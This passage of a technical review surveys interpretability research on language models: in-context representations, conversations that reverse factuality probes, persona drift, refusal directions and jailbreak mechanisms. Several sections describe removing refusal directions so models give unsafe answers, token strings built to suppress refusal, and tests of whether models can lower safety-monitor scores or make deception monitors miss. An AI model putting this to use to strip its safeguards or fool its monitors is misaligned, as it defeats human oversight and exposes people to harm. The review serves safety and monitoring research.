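| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid was still visible in the plot without the 32 strongest induction heads, although the model now predicted badly, but it disappeared without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of mixing each word's activation with the previous word's.

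The four-word ring shows how mixing could produce such a shape. Give the words vectors a, b, c and d, each of length 1 and all at right angles, so that they contain no trace of the ring. Every pair is then at a squared distance of 2, and the energy is 4 × 2 = 8. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

A = a + (b + d)/2, B = b + (a + c)/2, C = c + (b + d)/2, D = d + (a + c)/2

The difference A − B is (a − b − c + d)/2, with a squared length of 4 × ¼ = 1. The difference A − C is a − c, with a squared length of 2. Neighbours are now at distance 1 and opposite words at distance √2, so the four points form the unit square from the earlier example, with an energy of 4. Arditi did the same for the grid, using 16 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and a single round of mixing made the grid visible.

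Individual activations also fit this account. When "math" followed "plane" in the walk, its activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) independently reproduced Park and colleagues' main finding and extended the analysis to other graphs.

As Arditi acknowledges, mixing does not explain why the grid appears only after many words. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Better averaging over a longer text cannot be the whole reason, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its theory, activations of the same word cluster more tightly as the context grows, and successive layers favour patterns that change only gradually from one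 neighbour to the next. The theory also predicts that a few errors in the prompt will do little damage to the geometry, and the paper reports supporting experiments.

### Evidence that the model does more than copy

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then mixed stretches of walks over the two. With equal amounts of each, the activations showed both the grid and the ring, in separate, orthogonal sets of principal components. They argue that copying would have produced one blurred mixture.

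This argument has weaknesses. Principal components are at right angles because the method constructs them that way. And if mixing adds both the grid neighbours and the ring neighbours to a word's vector, the sum contains both patterns, so it isn't obvious that they would blur. The energy measurement doesn't support the argument either. On the ring, the normalised energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, although it should fall as the geometry improves.

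Their interventions are more informative. They paired a grid-walk prompt with a ring-walk prompt that ended in the same word, and copied the last token's activation from the grid run into the ring run. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never occurred next to that word in the ring prompt. However, the long grid prompt had probably contained those word pairs, so the copied activation could already have included predictions that induction heads made during the grid run.

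Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model by adding the average difference between its grid and ring activations. This recovered 45 per cent of the gap in preference, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel. The steering result supports some role for the representation, but steering the model towards particular pairs it had not seen was much harder.

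A test with unseen pairs in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence against exact copying. Each place on a hidden four-by-four grid stood for four words with similar meanings, and whenever the walk reached a place, the model was given one of its words at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the context. Gemma 2 27B still favoured these pairs, though less strongly than pairs from the context. Repeating exact pairs cannot explain this, but a looser kind of copying might. A head that matches "rain" with a related word could retrieve a suitable neighbour.

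### Whether the model can use its map

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the graph-shaped geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then tested whether the models could use it. In one version of the task, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply and the model only had to continue it, which all the models did reliably. In the other version, the same walk was in the user's message, and the model had to begin a new reply with the next word. Accuracy was much lower in this version, although the geometry was at least as good and only a few formatting and instruction tokens separated the walk from the answer.

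They then set a task that requires knowing the layout. After the walk, the model saw pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two places down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the best open model was about 40 per cent accurate. For a one-step rule, that is little better than the 33 per cent a model would get by naming any neighbour it had seen. For a two-step rule it is more impressive, because the right answer never directly follows the given word in the walk.

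Some models exceeded 75 per cent on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations matched the grid less well in the pairs than in the walk. The map that formed during the walk did not fully carry over to the pairs, where the model had to use it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line but failed almost completely on grids. The Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid. Newer models may well do better. The researchers could not inspect the activations of these closed models, so the comparison provides little evidence about their internal maps.

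Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert". This fits Arditi's view that the geometry is a by-product, but it does not invalidate Park and colleagues' causal test, because a model may use the graph-shaped components to choose the next word and still be unable to use them for another task a few tokens later.

### Other kinds of context

A random walk is an unusual text, and its effects on geometry may not be typical. Hosseini and colleagues compared several kinds of context by measuring how straight a path the activations follow from one token to the next. If xₖ is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the angle between two steps is

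cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) )

The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0, and changing the last point to (1, 1) gives a right angle. The researchers averaged these angles over a sequence and subtracted the average at a later layer from the average at the first layer. A larger result means the model has straightened the path more. A straight path might make prediction easier, because the next point lies roughly in the direction of the last step.

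In Gemma 2 27B, the middle layers straightened ordinary stories much more than the same words in random order. On a six-by-six grid of words, straightening increased as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening had a 0.99 correlation with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours, but this was based on only five context lengths.

Question-and-answer examples had a different effect. In one task, the prompt listed countries and their capitals, with "Q:" before each country and "A:" before each capital. With more examples, the path through the repeated formatting became straighter, while the path through the answers did not change. In a set of riddles, the path through the answers was less straight with eight examples than with none.

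Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model family, and the researchers did not change the activations to test whether straightness affects the answers. An answer such as "Riga" is also very short, which leaves little path to measure. It is safer to conclude only that a geometric change that accompanies learning in one task may be missing in another, so it would be a poor general sign that a prompt has taught the model something.

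### What this means for security

Neither Yousefi and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested an attack. They measured how activations change when a model learns a task that the user wants it to learn, using prompts that contained harmless points, sentences and words. Their results do not show that someone could use examples to weaken a refusal, that safety training would prevent this, or that a monitor could detect it.

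Park and colleagues worked mainly with a version of Llama that had not gone through safety training, so studying its behaviour could not have answered these questions. Yousefi and colleagues mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. They hope that understanding how examples shift representations will help detect and prevent it, but they did not build or test a defence.

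Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that people can exploit this kind of adaptation to give a harmless word a harmful meaning inside a model. They concluded that safety training should act on representations.

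## How a conversation changes what a direction stands for

Like other context, a conversation can change what a model represents. It can also change what a direction means, so a direction that researchers found beforehand may have a different meaning a few turns later. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They had to design the experiment carefully, because a probe that seems to detect factuality may be detecting something simpler.

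### Finding a factuality direction

The researchers used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A language model rewrote each question so that the opposite answer became correct, and the researchers removed unclear cases by hand. This gave them equal numbers of questions with "Yes" and "No" as the factual answer. They showed Gemma every question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

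To summarise how well a direction works, they defined a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over the questions

where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. Suppose a probe only detects the word "Yes", scoring it 1 and "No" 0. Questions with the factual answer "Yes" contribute 1 each and the others −1, so the margin over a balanced set is 0.

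A shift that affects both answers equally also cancels out. If the scores for a question fall from 3 and −3 to 1 and −5, its contribution is still 6. But the sum can hide differences between questions. Contributions of 2, 2 and −5 add up to −1, although the probe ranks the answers correctly for two of the three questions.

### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt announcing that it was opposite day, followed by two questions with absurd answers, such as one placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After the announcement, the probe on Gemma separated factual from non-factual answers to unrelated science questions much less well, and after the two examples it scored the non-factual answers higher. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 11.8 per cent, so it was mostly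 answering in line with the opposite-day prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model considers right to give. This is normally the factual answer, so the training questions could not distinguish the two. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents whether an answer is true and the second whether it suits the conversation. Without the prompt, factual answers lie at (1, 1) and non-factual ones at (−1, −1), and a probe with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) separates them. On opposite day, factual answers lie at (1, −1) and non-factual ones at (−1, 1). A probe with weights (0, 1) now gets every question wrong, one with weights (1, 1) scores every answer 0, and only the one with weights (1, 0) still works.

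The researchers therefore retrained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. Factual answers fell on the same side of the new direction in both cases, and they used it to study longer conversations.

### Conversations that reverse the ranking

They replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's part. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed as well, as these accuracies show:

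| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than results on questions such as whether a model has conscious experiences, because people disagree about the factual answers to those. The reversal appeared in most layers where the probe could detect factuality, from about layer 24 onwards. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. An older method, which finds a direction from the consistency of yes/no answers without labels, was no more stable. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general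 facts.

The results were similar whether Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation or was given replies it hadn't written. When Gemma wrote its own, the researchers changed the user's messages only where its replies required it.

The ranking can also change back quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, the researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user revealed that this was an evaluation and the model criticised its own replies. The margin moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

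Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved when a user asked for a story and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

These probes read an answer that is already there, so they can't show whether the direction influences which answer the model gives. To test this, the researchers fitted another direction at the token just before the answer and steered the model along it. With no conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to say "No", but after the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with no conversation. A steering vector tested in one long conversation may therefore have a different effect in another.

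### Belief, role or a wrong label

The conversation may change what the model believes. Or the model may be playing a role, and its activations may represent what is true from the character's point of view. The direction may also have always tracked something other than factuality that happened to coincide with it in the training questions, as it did before the retraining.

If the model's belief had changed, the change should persist when the model switches roles, so the swings in the two-sided argument are evidence against the first explanation. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play, which would also explain why stories have less effect. But even if the model is role-playing, the direction could still be mislabelled. The probe might be measuring what the current speaker would affirm rather than factuality.

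A probe trained on many conversations that reverse a model's answers, then tested on a new one, could show whether the model still represents which answers are true. If the probe still ranked factual answers first, the model would have represented the truth throughout, and the original direction would have been measuring something else. This outcome is plausible because Ying and colleagues' general truth probe worked even when a model changed its answer to please a user. If probes failed at every layer and token position, the model would more likely have stopped representing the truth of these statements.

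Behaviour is another test of belief, since someone who believes a claim will usually defend it and draw conclusions from it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They used false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and false statements that it would have rejected, on the same topics. After a model asserted a claim, they challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

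A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character in every test answer. Yet the probe scores for the character's false beliefs stayed close to those for the matched falsehoods, with only a small difference in their favour. Fine-tuning gave a range of results. Here the shift is measured on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one:

| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards true | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
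|---|---|---|---|
| On answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that also trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, here mainly harmful medical advice. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

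Playing a prompted persona therefore seems to leave the representation of truth mostly intact. That makes the chakras result harder to explain, because there the ranking reversed without any change to the weights. One difference is that the replayed conversation contained many statements on the topic that appeared to come from the model itself, whereas a persona prompt mainly describes a character. The two groups also used different models. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether Gemma defends its claims when challenged after the chakras conversation.

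### The assistant axis

If conversations change a model's role, it would help to measure how far the model has moved from its usual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five instructions per role and 240 questions, or 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that did not fit the role, they averaged the rest to get an activation vector for it. They then defined the axis as

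v = μ_assistant − μ_roles

where μ_assistant is the average activation when the model behaves as usual and μ_roles is the average over all roles that it fully adopted. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the direction along which the roles differed most. Consultants and reviewers were close to the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were far from it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations move a model along the axis by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in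 where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. A model's position thus depends heavily on what the user has just written, which fits the quick reversals in the two-sided argument.

Drift was also associated with harmful behaviour. The researchers had models answer a harmless question in a role and then asked a harmful one. The first response's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed, which leaves at least 73 per cent of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as demons.

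Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v now has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They set τ close to the average position of the normal assistant and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

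Capping reduced harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these kinds of prompts, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. They also replayed conversations in which the original model had encouraged a simulated user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model recognised signs of distress or suggested talking to other people.

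Capping depends on the axis keeping its meaning throughout a conversation, and Gemma's changed response to steering shows that not every direction is guaranteed to do so. An experiment could combine the two studies by capping a model during the chakras conversation. If this brought the factuality margin back above zero, it would be good evidence that the change of role causes the reversal.

### Context as evidence

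Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat such changes as belief updates. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes/no answers that fitted a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and steered the model at different strengths. They measured how likely it was to answer the next question as that persona would.

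Bayes' rule says that the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are its earlier odds multiplied by how much better it explains the evidence than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and their model of the log odds is

log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial inclination towards the persona, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ measure how strongly steering and examples, respectively, affect the log odds x, and α accounts for each further example adding less than the one before. Log odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

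For example, suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = ½. Without steering, four examples give log odds of −4 + 2 = −2, a probability of 12 per cent. Sixteen examples give log odds of 0, or 50 per cent, and 36 give 2, or 88 per cent. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model reaches 50 per cent after 4 examples instead of 16. A small addition near the halfway point can therefore change behaviour abruptly, even if many earlier examples seemed to have little effect.

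Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to average behaviour. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The predicted and measured halfway points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula covers only two alternatives and fails when steering is too strong. In some other models, steering had no clear effect.

"Belief" here means how strongly the model favours one pattern of behaviour over another. A model could become more confident that it is playing a believer in chakras without changing how it represents chakras, so these results do not rule out role-play. The number of examples alone also cannot explain why one exchange of self-criticism undid so much of a long conversation. That exchange would have to count as far stronger evidence than an ordinary example.

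### Changing activations on instruction

An explicit instruction can also change what a model represents. In an experiment reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They measured how closely the activations on the sentence matched a vector for the word. The match was stronger when the models were told to think about the word, but it was above the baseline even when they were told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect.

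A 2026 replication found the same difference in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and no clear trend with size. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters showed it, so the cause may be simple. For example, the instruction might make attention heads copy more information about the named word, without the model having access to its own activations.

Models' control over their own activations is imprecise. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 concepts. It measured control as the increase in activation for the concept the model was told to think about, minus the average increase for the other 29. The subtraction removes any general effect of asking a model to think. Models made large timing errors when told to think about the concept only during the first half of a sentence or only after the fourth word.

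For safety, it matters more whether a model can lower the score of a monitor, a probe meant to detect something such as deception. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) asked models to raise or lower a score computed from their activations and showed them the result after every turn. Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale when it could choose what to write. But other capable models moved Gemma's scores about as much when they wrote the sentences, so the main skill was probably learning which sentences score well.

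The researchers then gave ten models a fixed sentence, which left them no choice of words. They compared the effects of instructions to raise and lower the score, using sessions with random scores to correct for other changes. Three models showed some control, with differences of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points after 30 turns. In a similar test with six safety monitors and eight models, no model lowered its monitor scores as instructed, and one raised them slightly. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more control.

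### Consequences for monitors

Unintended drift currently looks like a bigger problem for monitors than deliberate evasion. Baldelli and colleagues found that monitor scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the model saw real or random feedback. If a monitor raises an alarm above 50 and a deceptive sentence's score falls from 60 to 35 during a conversation, the monitor will then miss that sentence, even if deceptive sentences still score higher than honest ones.

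Adjusting the threshold can correct a shift like this if all the scores move together. It cannot correct a reversal, because deceptive sentences would then score lower than honest ones whatever the threshold. An operator might detect a reversal by testing the monitor during a conversation on facts about the subject being discussed, but someone would need to know the right answers. Testing it on general facts would not be enough. In the chakras conversation, the monitor would have passed such a test even though it ranked claims about chakras in reverse.

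The format of a conversation can also affect how well a probe works. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on plain statements and applied them to the same kind of statements inside a chat message. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe at layer 56 still had an AUC of 0.92, but those at layers 24 to 30 fell to chance. Developers could train monitors on long conversations in the format where they will be used, but this may not cover every case. Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe worked on opposite-day conversations but failed on those about chakras.

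## How refusal is encoded inside a model

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, its activations must differ from those that lead to an ordinary answer. In 2024, researchers reported that the difference that causes refusal lies along a single direction. Later studies have found more directions and have questioned whether the original one represents refusal or only the harmfulness of the request.

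### The single-direction result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the mean activation for the harmless ones from the mean for the harmful ones, as Marks and Tegmark had done with true and false statements. This gives a different vector for each layer and token position, so Arditi's team tested the vectors on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

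Adding this vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The researchers also removed the direction by setting the activations' component along it to zero. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 10), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along the direction. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without this direction they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

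Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal. Their tests could not show whether other directions would also have worked. Suppose a model refuses when a + b exceeds 5, where a and b are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests lie at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Removing either direction from a harmful request's activation leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. Adding 6 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request. Each direction therefore passes both tests, even though the model relies equally on the two.

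### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, instead of averaging activations, to search for additional directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They wanted adding more of a direction to steadily increase the chance of refusal, and removing it to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

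The optimised directions had fewer side effects than the difference in means. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. The difference in means had evidently included something besides refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call refusal cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

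λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, this is a quarter of the plane. The example with a + b has such a cone, because every direction between the two axes also passes both tests. Negative values of λ are not allowed, since they could work against refusal.

To test the cones, the researchers sampled 256 directions from each one, removed them one at a time and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in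 the smallest).

A cone alone does not show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The model in the example checks only one sum, yet it still produces a cone. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are independent in this sense if, at every layer,

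cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

where x is the normal activation and x₋μ is the activation when the researchers remove μ throughout the network. In other words, removing one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other. The optimisation found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means.

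This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, although a later layer might add the separate signals into a single score. All the directions were optimised towards the same target answers, so the search may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

A direction could also affect refusal when researchers remove it, even if it never varies with the text a model receives. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues ran an automated search for strings of tokens that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The search found such strings, and the model answered 36 per cent of the altered requests, about as many as when the researchers removed the direction directly. Text can therefore affect this direction, but the experiment does not show how often ordinary prompts do, because these strings were designed for that purpose.

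### Different reasons for refusing

Models may refuse a request for reasons other than harm, such as when it is too vague, requires an ability they lack or treats them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the difference in means to compute a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

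Gemma refused at similar rates when steered along any of these directions, rejecting at least 92 per cent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones. The wording of its refusals varied with the direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that all these directions act as a single control knob.

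At these strengths, the model refuses almost everything, so the directions can't differ much in how often they cause refusal. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, but there are exceptions even at full strength. The direction for incomplete requests made Qwen refuse only about half the requests of either kind.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences between them. Removing the direction computed from one set of safety refusals turned only 2 to 14 per cent of all refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70 to 87 per cent into answers. The paper's text also claims that removing the safety direction nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 per cent figure.

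Geometry can explain why the mixture works better. Suppose 11 unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other. Their average has length √(6/11), and its dot product with each vector is (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11 = 6/11. Dividing the dot product by the length gives a cosine similarity of √(6/11), or about 0.74, so the average is more similar to each vector than the vectors are to each other. One direction can therefore disable most refusals even if the model also uses others.

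Joad and colleagues also examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject. This fits the idea that different kinds of refusal have related directions with a shared component.

In some models, a single direction does not adequately summarize how refusal is encoded. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and reports that the best single direction predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A probe that used the whole activation reached 0.84 and 0.94, respectively. Under a strong attack, steering along the refusal direction restored no refusals.

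### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Most requests that a model refuses are harmful, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by collecting harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

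They compared activations at two tokens. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the fixed text that chat software adds after the request to mark where the reply begins. At each position, they calculated the average activation μ_r for correctly refused harmful requests and μ_a for correctly accepted harmless ones. They then scored the mistakes with

s = cos(x, μ_r) − cos(x, μ_a)

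A positive score means the activation is closer to those for harmful, refused requests. At the end of the request, the scores mostly reflected harmfulness, and harmful requests scored as harmful even when the model answered them. At the end of the added text, the scores reflected whether the model would refuse, even if the request was harmless. The models refused fewer harmful requests when the added text was missing, which suggests the refusal signal partly forms in that text.

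The differences in means at the two positions give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, respectively. In Llama 2 7B, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction could make models refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in two of the three models.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the answer indicating harm sounded less like a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answers for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against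 the refusal direction did not.

These results show that the two directions have different effects. They less clearly support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Steering towards refusal may favour the word "No" itself, and steering away from it may favour "Certainly". Either effect could hide a change in judgement by pushing the model towards the answer it would have given anyway.

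The separation matters because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal could catch requests that a check for refusal would miss. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. On harmful requests that Qwen2 7B had accepted because of persuasive wording, Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate and Llama Guard 18 per cent. On requests hidden in longer prepared prompts, Latent Guard was 54 per cent accurate and Llama Guard 91 per cent. Latent Guard's scores hardly changed after the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

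Harmfulness and refusal can also appear at different depths. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), the activations for three forms of prompt were already distinguishable in the first layer, but a direction that predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.95 appeared only at layer 31, and the best predictions came from layers 50 to 55. A clear difference between two groups of prompts is therefore not enough to explain why a model refuses one of them. The depth of refusal signals also varies between models. Zhao and colleagues found strong signals in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier layers of Llama 2 13B can still contain harmful information when the model's final output is safe.

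### How jailbreaks shift activations

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Arditi and colleagues examined a jailbreak for Qwen 1.8B that adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens after the request. Across 128 harmful requests, this string reduced the expression of the refusal direction in the last token's activation to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it strongly expressed. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction normally attended to the request. With the jailbreak, they attended mainly to the added string, so less information about the harmful request reached the last token. This explanation covers one string in one model, and other jailbreaks may work differently.

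In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a request. In the four models they studied most closely, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

They then subtracted these vectors from the activations during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. They also repeated the test after removing the component along a harmfulness direction from each vector. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks that still worked:

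| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak restored refusal for other types, even when the prompts had little in common. Ball and colleagues infer that the jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that in most of the models a large part of this mechanism is lowering the harmfulness signal. But the types that lowered the signal most were not the most successful, so the lower signal probably does not fully explain why the jailbreaks work.

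The restored refusals are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they seem. In most of these models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from harmfulness, so subtracting them strengthened the harmfulness signal. A strong enough signal can cause refusal no matter how the jailbreak prevented it. The vectors also usually worked less well without their harmfulness component, which fits this explanation.

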